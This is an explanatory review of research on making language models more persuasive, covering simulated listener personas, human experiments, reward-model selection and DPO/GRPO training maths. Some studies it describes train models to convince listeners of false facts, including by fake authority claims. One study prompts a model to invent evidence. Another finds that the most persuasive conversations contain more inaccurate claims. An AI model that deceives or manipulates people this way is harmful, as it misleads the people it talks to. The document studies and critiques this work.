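Listeners with an identity threat were the easiest to persuade when Qwen or GPT played them and the hardest when Claude did. The last two columns cover only eight profiles each, so their order could be due to chance, but the drop from 80% to 30% for identity threat is based on 20 profiles. A language model wrote the profiles, and the researchers had no human check them. They say PersuArena is for controlled training and that they do not claim it has human-level realism.

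### Life experiences in A Thousand Faces

Two people can hold the same belief and want the same thing but need different arguments. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of two people who find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, while the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent may persuade the first, but the second needs someone else to take on the work.

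Their dataset has 1,000 personas on 200 topics, such as health rumours and false claims about public spending. Each topic has checked evidence and five personas with different reasons for their initial view. AI agents wrote and reviewed the profiles, which cover relevant experiences, trusted sources and what might change the person's mind. The agents also wrote 4,522 social media posts that indirectly show the personas' reasons for their views.

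Troy, for example, owns a small telescope and blames the sun for recent warming. The persuader points out that solar activity doesn't match the temperature trend. If the model playing Troy isn't given his background, it agrees in its first reply to correct what he has told others. When it is given his background, it answers that objects stay warm after a heat source weakens, so the warming could lag behind the sun. It concedes only when the persuader adds that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which Troy's explanation can't account for.

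A background can also make a listener more consistent. Fiona believes that the UK spends £60 million on asylum support, and the persuader tells her that the figure is £4.0 billion. Without a background, she was surprised by the number in one run, asked to see the accounts in another, and recalled the old figure in a third. With her full profile, which includes experience of telling a walking group's actual receipts from illustrative sums, she asked in all three runs whether the total came directly from the accounts or from someone's estimate. Good personas should make listeners differ from one another while keeping each listener consistent across runs, but the MADS entropy score can't distinguish variation between listeners from variation between runs.

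Zhuang and colleagues also compared full profiles with short ones that kept only the person's basic identity and starting view. In six-round conversations, listeners with full profiles used 4.10 personal reasons to judge the arguments, compared with 2.09 for those with short profiles. Their profiles supported 85.0% of what they said about themselves, compared with 63.4% for those with short profiles. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a longer profile contains more reasons to use and leaves less to invent. DeepSeek played both speakers and also scored the results.

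The personas were hard to persuade. With DeepSeek as listener and the best of three persuasion methods, 37% accepted, compared with 89–100% on three older datasets. But these listeners are prompted to examine each challenge through their strongest existing reasons, and the judge counts only explicit acceptance without unmet conditions. Such instructions can make a listener harder to persuade without making it more lifelike.

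### Inferring a hidden persona

Han and colleagues tested whether a persuader can work out who it is talking to. Their simulated listeners debate opinions taken from ChangeMyView, seek counselling or respond to everyday requests such as a lift to the airport. Each listener has a hidden profile covering education, occupation, hobbies, personality, politics and way of speaking.

Giving ten models the true profile raised their persuasion scores by 18% on average. Han and colleagues then had a separate model, the profile analyser, guess the profile from the conversation so far. For the analyser, they tried DeepSeek-v3.2 and a much smaller Qwen model they had trained for the task with GRPO. As a control, they gave the persuader the least similar profile in their collection. The results below are for DeepSeek-v3.2 as persuader. Similarity measures how closely the wording of two profiles matches,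 and identical profiles score 100. The maximum effect score is 9.

| Profile given to the persuader | Similarity, debates | Effect, debates | Similarity, requests | Effect, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.81 | – | 3.34 |
| Least similar | 47.3 | 5.17 | 48.1 | 3.08 |
| Guessed by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 48.6 | 5.64 | 51.7 | 3.42 |
| Guessed by trained Qwen | 52.4 | 5.70 | 49.9 | 3.82 |
| True | 100 | 5.87 | 100 | 4.53 |

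The guessed profiles were barely more accurate than a deliberately wrong one. They still helped, perhaps because a few relevant details matter more than the whole profile, as Han and colleagues suggest. Writing a profile may also help by making the persuader review what the listener has said. In debates, even the wrong profile produced about a third of the gain from the true one, so some of the benefit seems to come from having any profile to plan around.

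DeepSeek-v3.2 also played the listeners and scored the conversations. This setup may favour arguments that echo the listener's profile. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising arguments had only a small effect on human listeners.

### Comparisons with people

The best evidence that a persona makes a simulated listener more human comes from real ChangeMyView discussions. Han and colleagues removed the original poster's final reply and had a simulated listener write a new one. A judge model then rated how persuaded the listener sounded, and the researchers checked whether these ratings were higher in discussions where the real poster had changed their mind. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, adding a persona based on the poster's activity and writing style raised the score only modestly, from 60.5 to 66.9. The same judge's ratings of the real replies scored 96.0,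 so most of the error came from the simulated listeners.

In a smaller study, five people described themselves and held 50 debates with a persuader model. Simulated versions of them then debated the same model on the same topics. The judge gave the persuader similar average effect scores with people (4.94) and with their simulated versions (4.77), and the paired scores correlated at 0.45. The study had no simulated listeners without personas, so it can't show whether the self-descriptions helped. The scores also came from the judge, not from the participants' reports of whether they had changed their minds.

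Zhuang and colleagues asked three computer science students to rate 400 simulated conversations without knowing which dataset each came from. The students found the listeners' personal reasons easier to identify in A Thousand Faces than in the earlier dataset by Zhang and colleagues (6.62 versus 5.91 out of 7). They were judging whether the characters made sense, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. Separately, GPT-5.4 rated how openly listeners explained their thoughts and feelings, from 1 to 10. People in the PersuasionForGood conversations averaged 4.0, the simulated listeners in A Thousand Faces 5.0 and those in the earlier dataset 5.6. Even with detailed backgrounds, simulated listeners explained themselves more than people did, although the topics also differed.

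The outcome also depends heavily on which model plays the persona. Zhuang and colleagues gave three models the same profile, conversation and latest message, and checked whether the replies accepted the persuader's claim. The models agreed with each other in 89–96% of cases, but mainly because almost no reply accepted the claim. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.06 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated replies from a single model scored 0.15 to 0.40. In full conversations with the best persuasion method, the same 1,000 personas accepted 49% of the time when GPT-5 nano played them and judged the outcome, and 10% of the time when Qwen3.6 did.

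## Fine-tuning on successful conversations and selecting replies with a reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether training on successful conversations makes a model better at persuading people, a question simulated listeners can't settle. They ran three online experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, training models on conversations from the first and testing them in the other two. The listeners were UK adults on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The total of 76,977 participants counts 42,357 people, some of them more than once.

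Each participant read one of 707 political statements, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100, and the average of their answers was their attitude score. They then talked with one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them without revealing this aim. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but they averaged seven turns. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about dogs, office work or other harmless topics.

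A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than the text did. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

### Choosing conversations and choosing replies

Hackenburg and colleagues selected conversations by how far each person's final attitude exceeded a prediction for that person, because selecting the largest belief shifts would have favoured people who were easy to persuade. They first dropped six models whose conversations were less persuasive on average than GPT-4o's single message. They then predicted each person's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue, their age, politics, trust in AI and several other details, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude exceeded the prediction by the most. If someone starts at 40, has a predicted finish of 48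 and actually finishes at 55, the conversation scores 7. If someone moves from 70 to 80 with a predicted finish of 78, the conversation scores only 2, although the belief shift is 10 points.

This left 9,270 conversations for supervised fine-tuning and about 1,000 for checking the result. The researchers trained the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta. Both had already learned to chat from 100,000 ordinary conversations.

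The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations, including unsuccessful ones. It was trained to predict the conversation's final persuasive effect, the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. The last three tasks were meant to stop it from memorising the training data.

*Best-of-k selection* means picking the highest-scoring of k drafts at each turn. The second experiment used 12 drafts and the third used 20. This method doesn't change the persuader's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the combined method, the fine-tuned Llama models wrote the drafts.

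The table gives the effect of each version on human listeners, in points above the control group. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third. The researchers couldn't fine-tune the commercial models on the conversations.

| Persuader | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
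| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

Across both Llama models, fine-tuning added 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so the true effect may be zero. Selecting replies with a reward model added 2.32 points, almost a third of the 7.3-point baseline. Using both methods was no better than using the reward model alone. For commercial models, the reward model added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, for an average of 0.63.

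Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise the smallest model, which rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their conclusion that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems seems too strong. A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose every one of the small model's replies. Someone running Llama on a laptop would have neither that model nor those conversations, and the experiments didn't include a smaller reward model.

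### Why selection worked and imitation didn't

One likely reason is that a conversation's result depends mostly on the listener, even after adjusting for starting attitudes. The study's standard errors imply that final attitudes still varied with a standard deviation of about 15 points after this adjustment. If differences in what the model wrote account for a standard deviation of only 2 points, the arguments in the most successful quarter of conversations would be only about 0.3 points better than average, and the rest of those conversations' apparent success would come from the listeners. A model would therefore gain very little even if it copied these conversations perfectly.

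The reward model learns from the same noisy results, but it can average over thousands of them and compare successes with failures. It then chooses between replies to the same person, so differences between listeners no longer matter. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is roughly:

gain = r × s × m(k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those effects, and m(k) is how far the best of k random draws tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. For 12 drafts, m is about 1.63. If s is 2 points and r is 0.6, selection gains about 2 points. The values of s and r are invented, and a real conversation involves several choices rather than one, but the example shows how data that is poor for imitation can still train a useful reward model.

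The formula may also explain why commercial models gained less. Hackenburg and colleagues think these models may write more uniform drafts, which would make s smaller. Extra drafts would help little, because going from 12 to 20 raises m by only 15%. All the drafts in a conversation also had to follow the same assigned strategy, so if that strategy was storytelling, the reward model could pick the best story but couldn't pick a reply that used statistics instead. The researchers therefore expect a less restricted version to do better.

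Imitation was also limited by how persuasive the imitated model was. Most of the selected conversations probably came from GPT-4o, the only model used in the larger of the two rounds of chats from which they were drawn. Since GPT-4o's own effect was around 9 points, copying it perfectly would have raised the large Llama model's effect by little more than a point.

These results don't rule out that fine-tuning can make some models more persuasive. Both Llama models could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so they had less to learn than a model that couldn't yet argue a case.

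### Model size, instructions and personalisation

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase would add 3.2 points. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training in ways it didn't disclose.

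The researchers also randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The most effective instruction, to present facts, evidence and new information, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Relative to the plain instruction, telling stories made no difference, appealing to the listener's moral values lowered the effect by 0.8 points, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, lowered it by 1.5. Human canvassers may do better with these methods, because people may doubt that a machine's empathy or stories are genuine.

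Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons in the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details included age, education, party and how important the person found the issue. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point.

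This result is evidence against the fear that a campaign with a file on every voter could persuade each one with an argument chosen for them. If people differed greatly in which arguments persuaded them, choosing arguments to fit the person should have helped more. However, the comparison model could still ask questions and answer objections, so the experiments measured only the value of knowing about someone in advance. That value may be small because a seven-turn conversation reveals much of the same information.

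The number of factual claims was a better predictor of success. GPT-4o counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions.

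The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point effect. The rest presumably came from better claims, better timing or something else in the replies that nobody measured.

### What happened to accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each of the 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. Overall, 81% of claims passed. For the Llama models, the two training methods had opposite effects:

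| Change from the untrained persuader | Fine-tuning | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | +0.26 points | +2.32 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | +0.42 | +1.15 |
| Share of claims rated accurate | +4.89 points | −2.22 points |

The improvement from fine-tuning probably also came from the teacher, GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 69% for the small Llama model and 74% for the large one. The Llama models trained to imitate it became more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive.

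The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, and the researchers found no clear loss when they used it with commercial models. Other changes reduced accuracy more. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the earlier, less persuasive version. In the newer version, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions called for information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

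These models may persuade because they make false claims, or the false claims could be a side effect of making so many claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests the second. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker ones.

To test this, the researchers told the large Llama model to invent evidence whenever a lie might work better than the truth. With this instruction, the model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that lying helps, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were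 never significantly more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less persuasive.

A campaign would probably combine the methods that work, so the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, based on their combination of language model, training, instructions and personalisation. Their average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

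It is doubtful that anyone could get such effects outside a study. The participants were a convenience sample, though weighting the main results to match the UK population barely changed them. The bigger problem is that participants were paid, and few voters may choose to spend nine minutes discussing rail policy with a chatbot without pay.

### Direct preference optimisation

Best-of-k selection requires a dozen drafts and a judge at every turn. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both by changing the persuader itself. Each training example has a message x, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the examples:

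L = −log σ(β × h)

h = log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to reply y, and π₀ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap h is positive if the preferred reply has gained probability relative to the rejected one since training began.

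Suppose that, in the opening example about the resident's worry about her father, some training raises the probability of the preferred reply from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers that of the rejected reply from 0.04 to 0.02. (Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The preferred reply is now 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, so h is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.10. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.640. With a larger β, a small positive h lowers the loss more, which tends to keep the model closer to its starting point.

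The loss can fall even if both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's likelihood falls further. The formula also doesn't include the size of the belief shift, so a pair of replies whose effects differed by 3 points counts as much as a pair whose effects differed by 30.

### Successive training stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compared fine-tuning and preference optimisation on human readers. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it in three stages, keeping a copy after each one:

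1. Supervised fine-tuning on web pages promoting conspiracy theories.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on short arguments from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, which also records readers' agreement before and after reading each argument.
3. Preference optimisation on pairs of arguments from the same dataset. Both arguments supported the same claim, and the preferred one had produced a clearly larger change in agreement.

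The third stage used *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a variant of DPO with the loss (h − 1/(2τ))². DPO always rewards a wider gap h, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap that the developer sets through τ. If τ is 0.5, the target gap is 1. Having a fixed target makes the model less likely to keep widening the gap for a pair that it already ranks correctly.

The 835 participants were US adults from Prolific. Each read texts on ten issues, including statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models personalised their texts using the reader's age, politics, values and other details. The control group read one-sentence statements such as "The penny should stay in circulation."

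| Source of the texts | Readers | Mean change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statements | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| Persuasive fine-tuning added | 175 | 0.178 |
| Preference optimisation added | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The changes are measured on the study's own agreement scale, so they aren't comparable with the 0–100 points above. Persuasive fine-tuning increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

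This result may be compatible with the finding that fine-tuning achieved almost nothing, because Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one that had just been trained to write conspiracy pages. The training instructions also changed, from giving an opinion of a text in the conspiracy stage to making a text more persuasive in the next stage. Some of the gain may come from the model arguing for a position instead of rambling about a topic. No group read texts from a model with persuasive fine-tuning but no conspiracy training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

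The result for preference optimisation is also less conclusive than it looks. Each group had about 175 readers, so a true gain of up to about 0.24 standard deviations remains plausible, which is most of the gain from fine-tuning. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so they added little new information. Each pair of ratings in that dataset came from a single reader, so many winning arguments may have won because of who read them.

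GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than a single sentence did, which is odd because it had instructions to persuade and the same personal details as the other models. GPT-4o's single messages had moved UK readers by 6.1 points. Differences in the issues or in how the texts were produced may explain the gap, but it is a reason for caution about the rest of the table. The effect of training also depended on how much readers agreed at the start, but the follow-up analysis of this is hard to reconcile with the averages. In that analysis, preference optimisation had a much smaller effect than fine-tuning on readers with typical starting views, yet its average effect was slightly larger.

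Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight. They measured agreement only immediately after participants read the texts, and participants could not get replies to their objections.

### Using DPO to choose a strategy

Preference pairs can also teach a model which kind of argument to use. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the listeners were language models, and the persuader always tried to make them accept something false. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. For example, the German writer Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and the persuader had to convince the listener that he worked in Paris.

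The persuader had 11 strategies, including flattery, repetition, appeals to authority and making a claim easy to read. No single strategy worked for every claim. In one test with GPT-4o as both persuader and listener, an appeal to authority convinced the listener that Roth is in Paris, but a long list of arguments failed. The opposite happened with the false claim that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai, where the list worked and the appeal to authority failed.

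To build the training data, Ju and colleagues had the persuader try different strategies on the same fact and recorded whether the listener accepted the false answer. They paired messages that succeeded with messages that failed, five pairs per fact, and dropped facts for which every strategy had the same result. Both messages in a pair concern the same fact and address the same model, so the comparison is fairer than one between different human readers. The loss printed in the paper matches the DPO formula except that it omits the reference model.

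The experiment used three small open models, trained on 3,000 facts and tested on 1,919 others. Each model also played the listener. In the most relevant test, the persuader is given no strategy and has to choose its own. The last column shows the untrained model's results when it was told to use the strategy that worked best for it overall.

| Model | Untrained, no strategy given | Trained, no strategy given | Untrained, told to use its best strategy |
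|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 41.6% (scarcity) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 55.3% (repetition) |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% (easy reading) |

Ju and colleagues report that training helped under nearly all strategies. This holds for LLaMA and Falcon, but Qwen got worse in 8 of the 12 conditions. When the models had to choose a strategy themselves, the two improvements were small enough to be due to chance, and giving an untrained model one line of instructions worked much better than training. The best strategy in the last column was picked using the test results, which slightly inflates its score, but not enough to explain gaps of 6 to 15 points.

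The models' choice of strategy also changed little. GPT-4o classified the strategy in each message, and LLaMA relied on the quality of its arguments in 71% of messages before training and 67% afterwards. Falcon changed more, and its use of flattery fell from 29% of messages to 18%, which makes sense because flattery was one of its weaker strategies.

These pairs do not favour honest arguments. In the message claiming that Roth was in Paris, the writer claims to be "a recognized scholar" and cites a journal study of Roth's time there. Under Ju and colleagues' rule, that message becomes a preferred reply because the listener believed it.

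## Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning can take the size of each belief shift into account. Several recent persuasion projects use GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems.

### One round of training

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns criminal trials into exercises for language models. One is the trial of George Gowens for highway robbery at the Old Bailey in January 1800. Ann Griffiths testified that he had knocked her down and torn a twenty-shilling note from her hand. Under cross-examination, she denied having been drunk but admitted that she had been arrested twice in the previous year.

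Suppose that the persuader argues for the prosecution and a second language model plays the juror. One round of training goes like this:

1. The juror model reads the charge and puts the probability of guilt at 0.20.
2. The persuader argues the case four times from this same starting point. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
3. After each conversation, the juror model states its probability again: 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90.
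4. The training software subtracts the first probability from the last, which gives rewards of 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70.
5. It adjusts the persuader's weights to make the better conversations more likely and the worse ones less likely. The juror model's weights stay frozen.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to persuade a frozen Qwen model with 14 billion. Each update used 16 scenarios, with four conversations per scenario.

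In step 5, GRPO gives each conversation an *advantage*, which is its reward r minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The four rewards have a mean of 0.35. Their squared distances from the mean average 0.0475, so their standard deviation is √0.0475 ≈ 0.218.

| Conversation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
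| 2 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

Conversations 2 and 3 moved the juror toward conviction, but training makes them slightly less likely because they scored below the group's average. Comparing attempts on the same case also reduces the distortion that easy listeners cause in data filtered by success. An easily convinced juror raises all four rewards, so no attempt gets credit for the juror's leniency. Luck still matters, because the juror model also picks its words partly at random and might respond differently if it heard the same argument again.

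Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. If the rewards were 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, a one-point fluctuation in the juror's answer would give the last conversation an advantage of +1.73, larger than that of the conversation above that earned 0.70.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Training adjusts the persuader to increase an objective that combines the advantages with two restraints. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a fairly simple form of it:

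J = (1/G) × Σ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL(π, π₀)]

G is the number of conversations in the group. The ratio ρᵢ compares the probability that the persuader now gives to its side of conversation i with the probability it gave when it produced that conversation. If ρᵢ is 1.1, the persuader has become 10% more likely to say the same things again. (The original version computes a ratio for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and averages over the reply.)

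*Clipping* limits how much the persuader can gain by changing its behaviour after one batch of conversations. With ε at 0.2, conversation 4 contributes 1.61 × 1.1 = 1.77 when its ratio is 1.1, and 1.93 when its ratio is 1.2. The contribution stays at 1.93 for higher ratios, so making the conversation even more likely brings no further gain. Conversation 1 has a negative advantage, so the persuader gains by making it less likely, but only until its ratio falls to 0.8. Because the formula takes a minimum, changes in the wrong direction are not clipped. If conversation 1 became 50% more likely, its contribution would drop to −1.72, and training would still act to make it less likely.

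Clipping has an effect only when developers reuse the same conversations for several updates, because every ratio is 1 until the first update. *DeepSeekMath* used a single update per batch, so clipping made no difference.

The *KL penalty* compares the persuader, π, with π₀, the frozen copy from before training that is also used in the DPO formula. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the frozen model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. If the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the persuader has become twice as likely to use a token, q is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19, multiplied by the weight β. The penalty helps keep the prose readable, but it is close to zero for a false statement that the original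 model would readily have made.

### How PPO differs

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, uses the same clipping but gets its advantages from a second network. This *value network* reads the conversation so far and predicts the final reward. PPO's objective is an average over tokens t:

J = average of min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

In the simplest version, Aₜ is the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that point. PPO usually combines several such comparisons from later in the text.

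Suppose the value network predicts a shift of 0.35 at the start of conversation 4, and 0.60 once the persuader has dealt with the question of Griffiths's drinking. The actual shift at the end is 0.70. The opening words have an advantage of 0.35 and the closing words 0.10. GRPO gives all of them the same advantage, +1.61, unless developers add rewards for single turns.

The value network is typically about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train when the reward comes only at the end. GRPO replaces the value network's prediction with the average reward of several attempts. This saves memory but adds computation in persuasion training, because each extra attempt is a whole conversation in which the listener model also has to generate replies. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it separate so that it doesn't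 affect the advantages.

### When every conversation gets the same reward

If all four conversations shift the juror by 0.30, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Software avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny number to the denominator or by setting the advantages to zero. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so the rewards provide no gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty remains, which pulls the persuader back toward its starting point. The same happens if all four attempts fail completely or all four convince the juror.

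Identical outcomes within a group are common with accept-or-reject rewards. If a listener accepts one attempt in ten, about 66% of groups of four have identical outcomes, nearly always four rejections. With 64 attempts per task, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the figure drops to 0.1%, but training requires 16 times as many conversations per task. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the problem more favourably, as a "natural curriculum" in which the model learns from tasks it gets right only some of the time.

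*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun et al., 2026) reports a collapse rate of 28–45% in mathematics training. Its remedy adds invented rewards to a group when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. With four correct answers worth 1 each and one invented reward of 0.5, the mean falls to 0.9 and each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5. The remedy reduced the collapse rate to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

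It has not been tested on persuasion in these experiments and might work badly there. Four correct answers to a mathematics problem should all be reinforced, but four successes with a listener who agrees to anything would also get a positive advantage, which would bring back the easy-listener problem.

A probability allows more distinct rewards than a yes or no, but it has a maximum, and a persuader can learn nothing more from a listener that reaches it every time. In some of Cheng, Shen and colleagues' tests, the average belief change was 0.500 with a margin of error of 0.000, which suggests that the listener always went from 0.5 to certainty.

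### Bayesian persuasion

Persuaders can also influence a listener by choosing what to reveal. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if the probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She can choose what kind of investigation to run, but she must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

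An investigation that always finds the truth would convict 30% of defendants, and no investigation would convict none. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
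| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first row are guilty, so the judge assigns each of them a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5 and convicts them all. The prosecutor gets convictions 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and reasons correctly.

But the judge's average belief stays at 0.3, because it is 0.5 for 60 defendants and 0 for the other 40. In the theory, the average stays the same for any listener who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and who understands how the persuader chooses what to say. The prosecutor gains only because the judge's decision has a threshold. If a persuader raises a listener's average belief across all claims, true and false, then the listener either doesn't follow Bayes' rule or doesn't understand how the persuader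 chooses what to say.

### Cheng and You's experiment

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to design a training environment. The claims came from Anthropic's persuasion dataset, ChangeMyView, debate.org and Perspectrum, a collection of claims and arguments from debate websites. The listener, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7. The persuader, Llama-3.2-3B, always argued in favour, and its reward was the gain in the listener's support.

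Training used about 2,700 instances, with PPO in one version and GRPO in the other. The KL weight was 0.001, compared with 0.05 in *Implicit Beliefs*, so little held the persuader close to its original style. These are the average gains in support after three rounds of conversation, in points on the seven-point scale:

| Source of claims | Untrained | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
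| ChangeMyView | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| debate.org | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Perspectrum | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With only one message, the average rose from −0.01 to 0.03 under both methods, a negligible gain. Even the three-round improvement was only a sixth of a point. The results give no reason to prefer either PPO or GRPO for persuasion, except that GRPO uses less memory.

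Cheng and You describe the trained model as comparable to larger ones. This is fair for Llama-3.3-70B, which gained 0.44 points with the same listener, but GPT-4o gained 0.62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 1.27.

The choice of listener made more difference than training did. With Mistral-7B as the listener, the untrained persuader gained 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 gained with the Llama listener. PPO raised this to 1.67 and GRPO to 1.58. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with PPO and to 0.87 with GRPO. The persuader had never trained with either model, so at least some of what it learned carried over to new listeners, although the improvement with Qwen was tiny.

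This was probably not strategic disclosure. In the printed prompts, the persuader receives the claim and the conversation so far, but no private evidence to reveal or withhold. Unlike the prosecutor, it also doesn't commit to a rule that the listener can see. The listener's prompt describes the persuader as someone who "still uses the information objectively", so the listener has little reason to discount one-sided arguments.

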